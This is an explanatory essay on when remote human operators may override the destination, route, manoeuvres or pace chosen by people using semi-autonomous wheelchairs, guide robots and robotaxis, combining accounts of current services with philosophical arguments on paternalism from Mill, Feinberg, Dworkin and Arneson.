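# When and how operators should override the travel choices of people using semi-autonomous robots in public space

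## What does it mean for an operator to override a user's travel?

Semi-autonomous mobility robots carry or lead a person through public space and do most of the driving themselves, while a human operator watches and can step in. Examples include self-driving wheelchairs in airports, guide robots for blind people and robotaxis (taxis without a driver on board). The traveller chooses where to go. The operator, who often works in a remote control room, may be able to stop the robot, reroute it or drive it directly. An override is an intervention that replaces the traveller's choice. Information, questions and warnings are not overrides, because they leave the choice with the traveller.

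### The airport case

A self-driving wheelchair is taking a woman with a bad hip to her gate along a route the airport set beforehand. Boarding starts in fifty minutes, and she wants to leave the route to visit a pharmacy one floor down. She selects the pharmacy on the chair's screen, and also the way there, a ramp thirty metres away, around the next corner. Two flights have just unloaded, and a member of staff in the control centre sees on the terminal's cameras that the ramp is full of people, several of them pushing luggage trolleys.

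The case is invented, but most of the equipment is real. Changi Airport in Singapore began rolling out such chairs in August 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Changi Airport rolls out autonomous wheelchairs after successful trials* (2026), they run on predefined routes, detect obstacles and people with sensors, and move only while the seatbelt is fastened. The rider has an emergency stop button and a control for calling assistance, and a supervisor at a control centre monitors every journey. Unlike the Changi chairs, the invented chair lets its rider leave the planned route and has a small joystick for shifting it to one side or changing its speed.

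The woman is the *user*, the person making the journey, whom the machine carries or leads. She knows why she wants the pharmacy, how little time she is willing to leave before boarding, and what a sudden jolt does to her hip, but not what is around the corner. She can pick a destination and a route, use the joystick, press the stop button and call for help, though she cannot easily get out and walk.

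The robot has a map and continuous sensor readings of the space around it, and it can drive, slow down and stop. Its sensors may detect a trolley or a child, but its software need not represent the reason for the trip.

The member of staff is the *operator*, the human who supervises the machine and can intervene. An operator may also be on site, such as an attendant standing by the ramp with a stop control. The user is never the operator, even with her hand on the joystick. The operator in the control centre has the wider view and knows about the crowd, but only through screens. The Law Commission (2023), which reviews the law of England and Wales, described the resulting handicaps in its advice to the British government on driving road vehicles remotely. Depth is hard to judge on a flat image, and the remote driver may not feel acceleration or the slight change in the steering that indicates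 an icy road. Much the same would hold for a wheelchair on a wet ramp. The operator also does not know, unless somebody asks, that the woman is going to fetch medicine.

A *bystander* is anyone else who might be harmed or have their way blocked. The people on the ramp will see a wheelchair coming, but they probably don't know where it is going or that someone is watching it from another room. They can control it only by stepping aside or standing in its path.

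Remote staff already supervise many machines with nobody on board. The Law Commission's *Remote driving* (2023) reproduces figures from a consultation reply by Starship, whose small robots deliver groceries along pavements in Britain and elsewhere. In about 14 of every 1,000 miles, staff authorise the robot to move or point it to a spot on the map. In about one mile in every 1,000, they intervene further, for instance to steer around an obstacle. Staff may also check a road crossing and confirm that the robot can go.

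An operator who halts a grocery delivery robot at the top of a ramp delays the delivery. The customer may be annoyed, and pedestrians may have to walk around the robot, but it has no user whose choice could be overridden. If the operator halts a semi-autonomous wheelchair, the person riding in it has to stop too, and if the operator turns it around, it takes that person somewhere they did not ask to go.

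Roboticists' usual definition of autonomy does not capture this difference. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 research papers and found 235 that defined robot autonomy, explicitly or implicitly. Of these, 178 defined it as how little a human operator is involved while the robot is running. By that measure, a delivery robot and an occupied wheelchair that need the same amount of remote help are equally autonomous. The measure leaves out the passenger's autonomy, although Kim and colleagues point out that a robot's autonomy can reduce or enhance the autonomy of the people around it.

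### Four levels of travel choice

The woman's trip involves four kinds of choice. She has changed her *destination* from the gate to the pharmacy. Her *route* is the ramp rather than the lift at the far end of the hall. On the ramp she will choose *manoeuvres*, such as keeping to the handrail, passing a trolley on the left or waiting for a gap. The choice of *pace or stopping*, meaning how fast the chair goes and whether it moves at all, arises throughout the trip.

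An operator can override some of a user's travel choices while respecting others. Suppose a wheelchair user chooses to take a ramp. If the operator sends her chair to the lift instead, this changes her route but not her destination. If the operator allows the ramp but holds the chair against the handrail, this changes only a manoeuvre, and a speed cap changes only her pace. Sending her back to the gate overrides both her destination and her route.

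However, an override at the lowest level can defeat a choice at the highest if it lasts long enough. An operator who holds the chair at the top of the ramp for half an hour has technically overridden only the user's pace, but by then it is too late for her to get to the pharmacy.

An override can also set a person moving. Suppose a user presses the stop button partway through a trip because her hip hurts, and the operator restarts the chair to clear the way for the people behind her. The operator has overridden her choice to stop, even though the chair is carrying her towards the place she wanted to reach.

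An override also differs from a limit that designers build in. Passenger Self Service's *Amsterdam Schiphol trials autonomous wheelchairs* describes an early trial at Amsterdam's airport in which passengers could change their destination as often as they liked, but the chairs travelled only on certain known routes. The designers had limited the choice of route before anyone sat down, whereas an override replaces a choice the user has already made.

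### From informing to taking over

The operator watching the ramp has at least eight things to choose from. They run roughly from the mildest to the strongest.

| Intervention | In the airport case | Choice that it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | The operator tells the user that the ramp is crowded and the lift is free | None |
| Ask | The operator asks whether she would rather take the lift | None |
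| Warn | The operator tells her that a trolley could hit her on the ramp | None |
| Slow | The operator holds the chair to a crawl | Pace |
| Steer | The operator keeps the chair by the handrail while she pushes the joystick towards the middle | Manoeuvre |
| Stop | The operator halts the chair before the ramp | Moving at all, for as long as the stop lasts |
| Reroute | The operator sends the chair to the lift, or back to the gate | Route, and in the second case destination |
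| Take over | The operator drives the chair, and her own controls no longer work | Potentially all four levels |

The order is only rough. A two-second stop hardly affects her, but a twenty-minute stop may burden her more than a detour by the lift would.

The type of intervention depends on what the robot does and what the user wants, not only on what the operator says. Suppose a woman in a semi-autonomous wheelchair is heading for a ramp, and the operator asks whether she would rather take the lift. If the chair keeps moving while she thinks, the operator has only asked a question. If the chair stands still until she answers, the operator has also stopped her. If she agrees to the lift, the chair turns away from the ramp exactly as it would under a forced reroute, but this is not an override because she chose the new route. A stop that she requests is not an override either. To tell whether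 an override has taken place, one has to know what the user wanted, which a record of the chair's movements will not always show.

Calling the action an "override" also doesn't imply that the operator did anything wrong. The operator might be protecting the people on the ramp, or might be protecting the woman from her own decision, which raises the separate question of paternalism.

### Who is driving, and whose choice counts

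Often the machine will intervene, rather than the operator. If the chair brakes because a child runs out in front of it, that is an *on-board safety function*, an automatic response that involves no operator. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an engineering standard for road vehicles that has since been revised, treats automatic crash avoidance in an ordinary car as a momentary intervention that doesn't change the driver's role. In a vehicle that does all its own driving, crash avoidance is part of the driving system. The woman may not be able to tell from her seat whether software or a person has stopped her.

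In *remote assistance*, the operator supplies information, approval or a suggested path, and the machine still drives. In the vocabulary published by the British standards body, BSI (2023), remote assistance includes advice to the vehicle, its occupants and other road users, but excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. The Law Commission gives two typical examples. In one, a vehicle meets roadworks that are not on its map, and a remote human supplies a new path around them. In the other, a vehicle stops before a large object in its lane, and the human sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed.

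In *remote driving*, the operator directly controls steering, speed or braking from a distance. The Law Commission uses a broader definition, under which a person is a driver if they perform any one of these tasks, even releasing a brake, or if they monitor the vehicle "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". By that test, an operator who watches the wheelchair, ready to press the stop button, would already be driving it, but a colleague who watches the same pictures to see whether the passenger needs help with her bag would not. The Commission wrote the definition for road vehicles out of the driver's direct sight, so it applies to an airport terminal only by analogy.

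A remote stop is hard to classify as either advice or remote driving. TRL, a British transport research organisation, wrote in its reply to the Law Commission that an operator who tells a vehicle to bring itself to safety is only advising it, but if the vehicle can respond only with an emergency stop, the advice looks very much like pressing the brake. Another respondent, the Academy of Robotics, proposed testing whether the vehicle always carries out the path the human commands, which would make it remotely driven, or its own software treats the human's instruction as one input among others. The Law Commission accepted that the boundary can blur and called it "a matter of fact and degree".

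Overriding is more complicated if the user has her own controls. In *shared control*, the machine combines the user's input with an automatic controller's to determine how it moves. If she pushes the joystick left and the controller computes a path that clears the handrail, the chair moves somewhere between the two. Kim and colleagues call this simultaneous control and distinguish it from exchanged control, in which human and robot take turns. An operator who intervenes in simultaneous control adds a third source of commands to those of the user and the automatic controller.

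These terms describe who is driving, not whose choice the driving serves, so they don't determine whether an override has occurred. An operator who sends the chair a new path to the lift against the woman's wishes is overriding her, even though this is remote assistance. If she asks for help getting to the pharmacy and the operator takes the controls and steers her down the ramp, the operator is driving remotely but not overriding her.

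### Stopping, and doing nothing

When a self-driving machine cannot continue, it goes to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable state that is usually a stop in a safe place. According to a best-practice guide from AVSC (2023), an American industry consortium, a road vehicle that meets circumstances its designers did not provide for brings itself to this state and can then request remote assistance. The second version of BSI's *Minimal risk events (MRX) for automated vehicles* includes cases in which a human requests the move to this state.

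The risk in this condition is minimal but not zero. The Law Commission gives the example of a vehicle that loses its connection and simply brakes along its current path. If the lane curves to the left, the vehicle may cross the middle of the road and stop in front of oncoming traffic. A vehicle that follows its lane while braking avoids this, but another vehicle may hit it from behind. The wheelchair moves far more slowly, but a stop can still do harm. If it stops at the top of the ramp, it is an obstacle where the crowd is thickest. Hard braking may hurt the woman's hip. She then has to wait there as her boarding time approaches, perhaps unable to leave the chair without help.

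An operator who has seen the crowd and could stop the chair is also making a decision by letting it roll on. A *missed intervention* occurs when the operator does not step in and preventable harm follows. An *unnecessary intervention* occurs when the operator steps in although no harm would have followed. Unnecessary interventions tend to be hard to identify afterwards, because once the operator has stopped the chair, nobody finds out how the woman would have fared on the ramp.

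The operator cannot put off the decision for long either, partly because of *latency*, the delay in sending information between machine and operator. Suppose the chair travels at one metre per second and the delay is a quarter of a second in each direction. The operator sees a picture that is a quarter of a second old, and a command takes another quarter of a second to arrive, so the chair covers half a metre even if the operator reacts instantly. If the operator thinks for two seconds, it covers two and a half metres. An operator who waits to see whether the crowd will thin out may find the chair already on the slope, where stopping may be worse than it was on the level floor above.

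## What can operators and users each do in systems now in service?

What operators and users can each do depends on the kind of machine and the level of travel choice, and companies decide much of it before any operator is involved. Most airport wheelchairs now in service would not let the woman with the bad hip set out for the pharmacy. A guide robot in a Tokyo museum would lead her to the exhibits she picked and stop if she let go of its handle. In a Tesla robotaxi, she could talk to a remote operator, who could also change her destination or lock the doors.

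### Airport wheelchairs

The regular service at Changi followed trials that began in March 2025. SATS (2026), the ground-handling company that runs the chairs, reports more than 13,000 passengers since then and says the chairs cover about 10% of the airport's daily demand for mobility assistance. For the trials, it invited only passengers who needed wheelchair assistance but could walk short distances on their own, and trained staff were available throughout the journey. This selection affects how the passenger count should be interpreted, because a rider who can stand up and walk away has a power over the chair that the woman with the bad hip largely lacks.

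Staff decide much about where a Changi chair goes. According to WHILL, which makes the chairs, airport staff send them remotely to arrival gates based on the flight schedule, and each chair then takes its passenger to a lounge for people with reduced mobility. Passengers with a connecting flight later ride from the lounge to their next gate. The service therefore sets the first destination before the passenger sits down, and the boarding pass more or less determines the second. A passenger who would rather have breakfast first can decline the chair or call for staff, but neither company mentions a way to send the chair somewhere else.

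Other airports let the rider choose from a list. AARP's *Robotic Airport Wheelchairs Make Getting to Your Gate a Breeze* describes WHILL's service at Miami and Los Angeles, where the rider taps a departure gate on a touchscreen and the chair follows a path that the company considers safe and efficient. At the time of the article, the chairs could not yet stop anywhere except the gate, whereas an attendant pushing an ordinary wheelchair would stop at a toilet on request. Winnipeg's airport had added toilet stops, so the limit comes from how each airport sets up the service rather than from the chair. The early Schiphol trial gave passengers more control by letting them change destination during the ride.

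Travel News' *Tech boosts accessibility at Rome Fiumicino* reports that four chairs serve fourteen gates and three lounges at the airport. Either passengers or assistance staff can set the destination on the chair's screen. Letting staff set it helps passengers who cannot use a touchscreen, but it makes the chair's records ambiguous. If an employee selects the gate when the passenger wanted the lounge, the chair will go to the gate and its log will show an uneventful trip.

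Riders can stop the chair at Changi, but it is less clear whether they can pause a trip. The stop button is for emergencies, and SATS does not say whether a rider who has pressed it can set off again without staff. Unbuckling the seatbelt would presumably also stop the chair, since it moves only while the belt is fastened. Neither control obviously suits a rider who just wants a minute to look at a shop window. In less urgent cases the rider can call for help, but what happens next depends on the staff.

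The published accounts are also vague about what the supervisor can see and do. SATS does not say whether the person who monitors each journey can halt or redirect an occupied chair. WHILL's *Autonomous Service*, the company's page for prospective customers, says its fleet software lets staff follow each chair's location, battery, availability and operating status, but does not mention live pictures. An operator with only that information could see that a chair had stopped near a ramp but would not know that the ramp was full of luggage trolleys. Changi's supervisors may well have cameras, as the operator in the invented case does, but the word "monitored" does not establish that anyone can see the passenger.

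According to WHILL's page, the company scans the building, sets the digital pathways and configures the routes before a service opens. Afterwards, it updates the maps and adjusts *speed zones*, the stretches of route where it sets how fast a chair may go. The company therefore largely decides both route and speed before a ride begins.

Newer trials keep to this pattern. Zurich Airport announced in November 2026 that it would test four chairs for three years. According to Blick's *Des fauteuils roulants autonomes débarquent à Zurich* (2026), staff explain the chair to the rider, it then follows a fixed route to the gate, and the rider can call for help with an SOS button. The routes avoid boarding pass checks, security and passport control. The aviation news report *Flughafen Zürich testet selbstfahrende Rollstühle* (2026) adds that they start at the waiting area for assisted passengers and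 at first lead only to the gates of one dock. Use is voluntary, and passengers can still ask for a human escort. The ground handler dnata is testing a chair at Dubai Airport, where it assists about two million people a year, but EconoTimes' *dnata Tests Autonomous Wheelchair at Dubai Airport as It Expands Assistance* (2026) gives no date for regular service.

Predefined routes thus limit choice before any operator acts. If the woman were using a Miami chair, no operator would have to decide whether to override her trip to the pharmacy, because the pharmacy is not on the screen. An airport could truthfully report that its operators had never overridden a passenger's route, but that would not show how much say passengers had. WHILL's statement that it has had no injury claims is encouraging about safety, especially as the company now reports more than a million rides and AviationPros' *WHILL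 expands autonomous mobility to 25 airports worldwide* puts its services at 25 airports and other facilities. But a claims record also does not count the people who wanted to go somewhere the chair could not take them.

The chairs limit some choices, but they may also give passengers independence from an attendant. Josie Byzek of the United Spinal Association, an American organisation for wheelchair users, told AARP that her partner has to alert staff, wait for an attendant and then be wheeled across the airport by a stranger. She found the self-driving chair more dignified. However, a passenger travelling without an attendant may lose the ability to ask for a detour. Whether independence or flexibility matters more will vary by person and by trip, so the option of a human escort is probably the most important choice these airports offer. Passengers have to make that choice before they set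 off, when they may not know that they will need a toilet on the way to the gate.

### Guide robots

A guide robot leads its user instead of carrying her, which changes what an operator can do to her. The AI Suitcase, developed in Japan and the United States, looks like a cabin bag with sensors on top. A blind user holds the handle and walks behind it. *Field Trials of Autonomous Navigation Robot for Visually Impaired People* (Takagi, Naito and colleagues, 2025) describes trials with about 2,200 participants up to September 2024, roughly a quarter of them visually impaired. The robot can move only while someone is touching a sensor under the handle, so the user can stop it by letting go, without pressing a button or explaining why.

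An operator can start the robot but cannot make it drag anyone along or roll off by itself. By comparison, a wheelchair rider who wants to refuse a movement has to find the stop button in time. Letting go of the robot, however, leaves the user in an unfamiliar building without a guide, and if she has left her white cane at home, she may have little choice but to take the handle again. One participant in the trials welcomed not having to carry a cane, but the researchers encourage people to use one with the robot, in line with Japanese traffic law. Carrying a cane also makes letting go a more practical way to refuse a movement.

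The user picks a destination on her own smartphone, by speaking or from a menu, or chooses a tour with several stops. In the first of the larger trials, in autumn 2022, 38 blind and visually impaired people each used the robot for between thirty minutes and an hour in an underground shopping district in Tokyo, where they could choose freely among 150 stores. Users have much more choice of destination than in a Miami wheelchair, though the robot still works out the path.

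An engineer with a laptop walked behind every user in that trial. The trial team had to get permission for each section of the passage separately, from subway operators, building owners and the national government, and the constant escort was part of the safety arrangements. Participants nearly bumped into people who were walking fast and had not noticed them, and the robot came close to hitting glass doors, signs and tables. According to Takagi and colleagues, the engineers kept users safe in these situations and dealt with technical faults. An engineer a few steps behind can speak to the user without a microphone and can see the robot, its user and an approaching passer-by at once, a view that no remote operator quite has.

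The robot went into daily service in April 2024 at Miraikan, a national science museum in Tokyo, and ordinary museum staff replaced the engineers. By the end of September, 1,288 people had tried it there. Visitors could choose a predefined tour of an exhibit about the planet's environmental crisis, or a free-choice tour of about three exhibits anywhere in the permanent exhibition. Some liked setting the order and being able to linger. One visitor said they sometimes had to compromise with friends over what to see, but didn't have to with the robot.

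Museum staff can use an app to start and stop the robot, check its condition, set and verify destinations and tours, review the audio the user is hearing, and upload logs with their comments when something goes wrong. They therefore share control over the destination with the user. The researchers do not report staff redirecting a visitor in the middle of a tour, and the function may serve mainly to set tours up. A sighted passenger going the wrong way has a fair chance of noticing, but a blind visitor following a suitcase robot through an unfamiliar museum might learn of a new destination only from her phone or on arrival. If staff did change the destination, it would be important to tell her.

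The complaints about lost pace in these trials were about the robot rather than the staff. On busy days at the museum, the robot often stopped to avoid other visitors, and one person felt uneasy because it stopped without warning. A participant in the shopping district thought that guide dogs made quicker decisions among pedestrians. In these cases, an on-board safety function repeatedly overrides the user's choice of pace without any operator involved. The user can stop the robot at any time but cannot make it move.

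Users sometimes have to help the robot manoeuvre. The designers left out a costly mechanism for climbing steps and expect users to lift the suitcase, which weighs about 15 kilograms in the indoor version and 30 in the outdoor one. The robot could enter a lift but not call one, so users had to find the buttons, about a metre and a half ahead of them, and the experimenters occasionally had to assist. During the outdoor tests in 2023, on a 400-metre route through a park, the robot sometimes failed to climb a three-centimetre kerb, and people nearby had to help. A bystander who helps in this way has more effect on the journey than an operator who can only press start or stop.

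### Robotaxis: advice or remote driving?

The best public account of what robotaxi operators can do comes from a dispute in which Edward Markey, a United States senator, asked the leading American companies in February 2026 how their remote staff worked. Seven companies answered. One of them, Aurora, runs driverless trucks and so has no users in the relevant sense, but its answer describes the prevailing model clearly. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that remote specialists give information or advice, and the truck acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so.

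Waymo, May Mobility and Zoox each say that remote staff can advise their passenger vehicles, but that the vehicle can reject the advice. When a Waymo car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a remote agent, who may suggest a path around an obstacle. Waymo says in its letter that the car usually resolves the situation before the agent answers. In one example from the company, a car delayed following a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it, then went ahead once the way was clear. May Mobility's agents suggest or approve driving choices that the vehicle may not make by itself, and the vehicle can reject, adjust or delay them. Zoox's remote staff may assess a scene or suggest a path, and the vehicle determines whether and how to follow their guidance.

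Tesla's operators can do more. They are supposed to help only when the car or a rider requests it, and they too give advice. But according to Tesla's letter, they may also drive the car directly as a last resort. They may take control only when the car is at or below 2 mph, and may then drive it at up to 10 mph. The stated purpose is to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. Short of driving, they can nudge the car forwards or backwards, restart its systems, lock or unlock the doors, and change the destination or a point along the way.

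Of the items on that list, the operator's powers to change the destination and control the door locks matter more to the passenger than the 10 mph limit. An operator who drives a stuck car out of a junction at low speed replaces a manoeuvre that the passenger had probably never thought about. Changing the destination overrides the choice for which she ordered the car, and the operator can do it without steering. Locking the doors could stop her from getting out, which is her last resort. There are good reasons for operators to have both powers. A rider who has fallen ill might want to go to a hospital, and one who cannot find the door release might need the door unlocked. Tesla does not say in the letter whether operators need the rider's agreement before using either power, or whether a rider can open a door that an operator has locked.

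The other companies stress that the vehicle can reject an agent's advice, but this protects the passenger only in part. The software checks whether a suggested path is safe, but no letter describes a check on whether the passenger wants to go that way. Suppose an agent guides a car around a blocked pick-up area and it ends up two streets from the entrance the passenger needs. If the road is clear, the safety check would not reject the path, although the extra distance may make the ride useless to someone who walks with difficulty.

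The line between advice and driving is also less clear than the companies suggest. Waymo says that it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and at fixed steering angles. The company had never used the tool outside training. The Law Commission's broad definition counts anyone who performs even one of the driving tasks as a driver, so an agent who used the tool might well qualify. Motional, another robotaxi company, says that its agents do not steer, brake or accelerate. In limited circumstances, such as an emergency scene, they may still direct the vehicle to move, or to stop safely while they assess the situation. The agent then decides that the passenger will wait, even though the vehicle carries out the stop.

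Motional's agents also have no access to cameras, microphones or other sensors inside the cabin. This protects the passenger's privacy, but an agent who orders a stop cannot see whether she is in distress or hear her object. At Tesla, a rider who has asked for help can talk with the operator over two-way audio. When the operator is deciding whether to override the rider's choice, that conversation may be more useful than another camera on the road.

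### Who is watching the trip?

A Changi supervisor monitors every journey, whereas Waymo deliberately has nobody do this. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is one agent for about 43 cars. Agents wait in a common pool, take a request from whichever car needs them, usually deal with it in seconds and go back to the pool, so the ratio does not mean that each agent watches 43 cars. Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides a week, an average of about 34 an hour for each agent on duty. These figures date from February 2026, when the company was expanding, so they have probably changed.

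Such an arrangement largely rules out the kind of override that began the airport case, where an operator notices a danger ahead and steps in uninvited. A Waymo agent will not notice the danger, because the car initiates contact. Tesla's operators can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them one. Zoox says it monitors its fleet, but its staff take part in a trip only after the vehicle sends a request. Tesla's operators therefore have to wait for a request even though they have the most power over a passenger's destination, while the Changi supervisor watches throughout but may be able to do little more than send a colleague.

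Waymo sends serious events to a separate Event Response Team, made up of its most senior agents, all based in the United States. The team responds to collisions, deals with the police and the rider, and arranges towing. About half of Waymo's remote agents work in the Philippines, and they do not handle these cases. The 70 agents on duty include the response team. By the time the team speaks to a rider, the journey has usually gone wrong already, and its members are deciding what happens to a person in a stationary car rather than whether to interrupt a moving one.

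How often remote staff alter a passenger's trip is unknown. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Senator Markey found none of the seven companies disclosed how often its assistants step in. He has asked the American road safety regulator to investigate. Motional did disclose that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Without the total number of interactions, these percentages do not show whether passengers now experience fewer interactions or remote staff now handle other problems instead.

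### What can a robotaxi passenger do?

Markey asked about operators, and the letters say very little about riders. Only Tesla's states that a rider can call for help and speak to an operator. None explains whether a rider can change the destination mid-trip, have the car pull over, or reject a path that an agent has proposed. Each company describes its cars sending requests to remote staff when the software is uncertain, but no letter describes a car sending such a request to the rider, who can look out of the window and may know the street.

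The letters describe several mostly technical ways in which a journey can be cut short. Waymo's cars pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a human confirms it, and look for a safe place to stop if they cannot keep a stable connection during remote assistance. If Motional's staff cannot resolve a problem remotely, the car stays in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone out to it. None of the companies states when its staff may end or redirect a ride against the passenger's wishes, for instance because she is behaving dangerously or seems unwell. Tesla's operators have the technical means to redirect her, but Tesla does not state in its letter what rule they follow when they use it.

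### User and operator powers compared

In the table, "none described" means that the companies' and researchers' accounts mention no such power. The machine may have it all the same.

| System | Choice | What the user can do | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport wheelchair | Destination | Pick a gate at Miami and Los Angeles, or a gate or lounge at Rome | Set the destination on the screen at Rome; send chairs to arrival gates at Changi |
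| | Route | Add a toilet stop at Winnipeg; otherwise none described | None described during the ride; company and airport fix routes beforehand |
| | Manoeuvre | None described | None described; the chair avoids obstacles itself |
| | Pace or stopping | Press the emergency stop at Changi; call for help at Changi and Zurich | Monitor the ride; remote stop not described; company sets speed zones beforehand |
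| Guide robot (AI Suitcase) | Destination | Choose by speech or menu, or choose a tour | Set and verify destinations and tours in the app |
| | Route | Choose the order of stops on a free-choice tour | Set a tour with a fixed sequence |
| | Manoeuvre | Lift the robot over a step; let go | None described in the app |
| | Pace or stopping | Stop at any time by letting go | Start or stop the robot in the app |
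| Robotaxi | Destination | Choose it when ordering; later changes not described | Change it (Tesla); none described elsewhere |
| | Route | None described | Suggest a path (Waymo, Zoox, Motional); suggest or approve driving choices (May Mobility); change the path (Tesla) |
| | Manoeuvre | None described | Drive at up to 10 mph (Tesla); prompt a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph (Waymo, unused outside training) |
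| | Pace or stopping | Call an operator (Tesla); asking to pull over not described | Direct a stop in limited circumstances (Motional); nudge the car, lock or unlock doors (Tesla) |

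## When is an override justified?

Tesla's letter describes how its operators can redirect a passenger, but not when they should. Philosophers have long debated when one person may forcibly stop another from taking a risk. Most of them had governments and laws in mind, so their answers need some adjusting before they apply to an operator watching a wheelchair roll towards a ramp.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

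In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks that an official, or anyone else, may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water. If the bridge is merely risky, however, Mill says that only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough. Others should then warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

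Mill therefore allows force where the danger is certain, the man does not know about it and nobody can thim in time. The woman with the bad hip does not know about the crowd on the ramp, but the ramp is thirty metres away, so at one metre per second the operator has about half a minute to tell her. It is also far from certain that the luggage trolleys would bump her. On Mill's view, the operator should tell her about the crowd, even if she has not asked, and let her decide. Mill likewise approves of compulsory labels on poison, because no buyer could wish not to know what is in the bottle.

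Now suppose workers have taken up part of the ramp's floor, their barrier has fallen over and the chair is two metres from the hole. The operator should stop the chair at once but may not hold it indefinitely. According to the commentary on Mill in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the ignorance of the man in Mill's example justifies restraining him, and the restriction is temporary. Once the woman knows about the hole, the operator needs another reason to keep her where she is.

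Sometimes an operator cannot warn a passenger for reasons other than lack of time. In the version of the bridge case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), the man speaks only Japanese, and people who cannot explain the danger may hold him until they find out whether he knows about it. Many airport passengers don't speak the operator's language, and some cannot hear a loudspeaker. A company that fits its chairs with poor speakers or offers messages in only one language will have more passengers its operators cannot warn, and so more occasions to stop them by force. Spending less on loudspeakers should probably not give a company a broader right to override people.

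### Danger to other people

The operator has a separate reason to stop the chair if it endangers other people on the ramp. Mill's central principle is that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. In *Paternalism* (1972), an essay on Mill, Gerald Dworkin assumes that only extreme pacifists and anarchists might dispute that preventing such harm can justify force. Danger to others is also a stronger reason to intervene than danger to the woman herself, because it does not depend on what she knows or how well she can reason. She cannot accept the risk of a bruise on behalf of a child in the crowd, as she can for herself.

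Mill adds that harm to others does not always justify interference. Someone who wins a competitive examination hurts the losers, and society rightly allows it. Waiting a few seconds behind a wheelchair is a loss of roughly that kind. Mill also warns that officials can abuse a power to prevent wrongs more easily than a power to punish them, since they can portray almost any free action as making some offence easier. Similarly, almost any movement through a busy terminal slightly raises the chance that somebody will get hurt.

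Several passengers are pushing luggage trolleys down the same ramp, and nobody stops them. If the chair is no more dangerous than a loaded trolley, an operator who stops only the chair is restraining the woman just because her chair can be stopped remotely.

Operators may also cite other people's safety when they are really worried about the user. Dworkin discusses a legal example of this reasoning, which he considers very dubious. The Rhode Island Supreme Court upheld a motorcycle helmet law partly because an injured rider might end up living at public expense. An airport could likewise argue that if the woman falls, staff will have to leave other passengers to help her. To check their own motives, operators could ask whether they would stop a delivery robot of similar weight and speed in the same crowd. The robot has no user to protect, so if they would let it through, concern for bystanders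 probably does not explain why they are stopping the chair.

### Soft and hard paternalism

If the risk falls on the woman alone, the operator may be acting paternalistically. Dworkin's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines paternalism as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will benefit them.

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguishes two forms of paternalism. *Soft paternalists* would interfere only when a person's choice is substantially nonvoluntary, for instance because of ignorance, coercion or drugs, or when they need to intervene temporarily to find out whether it is voluntary. *Hard paternalists* would sometimes override even a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice. In Feinberg's example, someone drunkenly agrees to a dangerous proposal. Soft paternalists would block the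 deal overnight, but if he agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, they have no grounds to stop him, however foolish the deal is.

Feinberg was writing about criminal law, but an operator can follow the same procedure. If there is no time to talk while the chair is moving, the operator can stop it before the ramp, tell the woman about the crowd and listen. If she says she knows and wants to go on, the operator should release the chair. Holding it until she changes her answer would no longer test whether she had chosen freely.

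Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005) explains Feinberg's view that a choice must be "voluntary enough", a standard that rises with the size and irreversibility of the possible harm. A *fully* voluntary choice must be free of factual mistakes, bad reasoning, unsuitable emotions and insufficient thought. Few people choose a corridor that carefully, so an operator who required a fully voluntary choice could stop almost anyone. "Yes, I saw them" is enough when the user risks a bruised shin, but if she could fall through the floor, the operator should make sure she has understood which part of the ramp is missing.

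Hard paternalists go further in cases like this one. A user wants to ride her outdoor robotic wheelchair along an unfenced harbour wall during a storm to watch the waves. Nobody else is nearby. She knows that waves have swept people off the wall, and says so. A path ten metres inland has nearly the same view.

A soft paternalist would let her go. Arneson thinks such deference can become fanaticism. He argues that any right can protect an interest to a greater or lesser degree. The right against theft, for example, covers a spare shirt button, even though losing the button hardly matters. The same is true of the right to run one's own life. Moving the user ten metres inland frustrates that right only slightly, whereas her life is at stake, so by his reasoning the operator may well be justified in overriding her.

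Dworkin also accepts some hard paternalism, but with more conditions. He thinks rational people would agree to certain restrictions as a kind of insurance against decisions that are far-reaching, dangerous and irreversible. He finds it easy to justify requiring seat belts, because they are little trouble and don't interfere with the trip. A ban on mountaineering is harder to justify, because climbing may be central to a person's life. On the harbour wall, it therefore matters whether the user is mildly curious or has photographed storms for thirty years, which the operator probably won't know.

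Dworkin would also place a heavy burden of proof on the authorities, who must show what the harm is and how probable it is. In his words, "better ten men ruin themselves than one man be unjustly deprived of liberty". He would require them to use an alternative that does not restrict liberty if one exists, even at great expense. An airport that followed this principle would send an employee to walk beside the chair before it sent the chair to the lift.

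Arneson points out that an override is no less paternalistic when the operator expects the user to be grateful later, because paternalism depends on the quality of her choice at the time. Her later approval cannot show that she had agreed to the override, though it may show that the operator guessed well.

### Capacity

Under soft paternalism, whether an override is justified depends largely on whether the person is able to decide. *Capacity* is the ability to understand the information relevant to a decision, weigh it, reach a choice and communicate it. People have or lack it for a particular decision at a particular time. A man with early dementia may be unable to plan a journey with two connections but still able to choose the pharmacy over the lounge. On another afternoon, he may direct the chair to the exit because he believes his fifty-year-old daughter needs collecting from school.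 The operator then has grounds to hold the chair and call someone because he is confused about his daughter, not because his booking mentions dementia.

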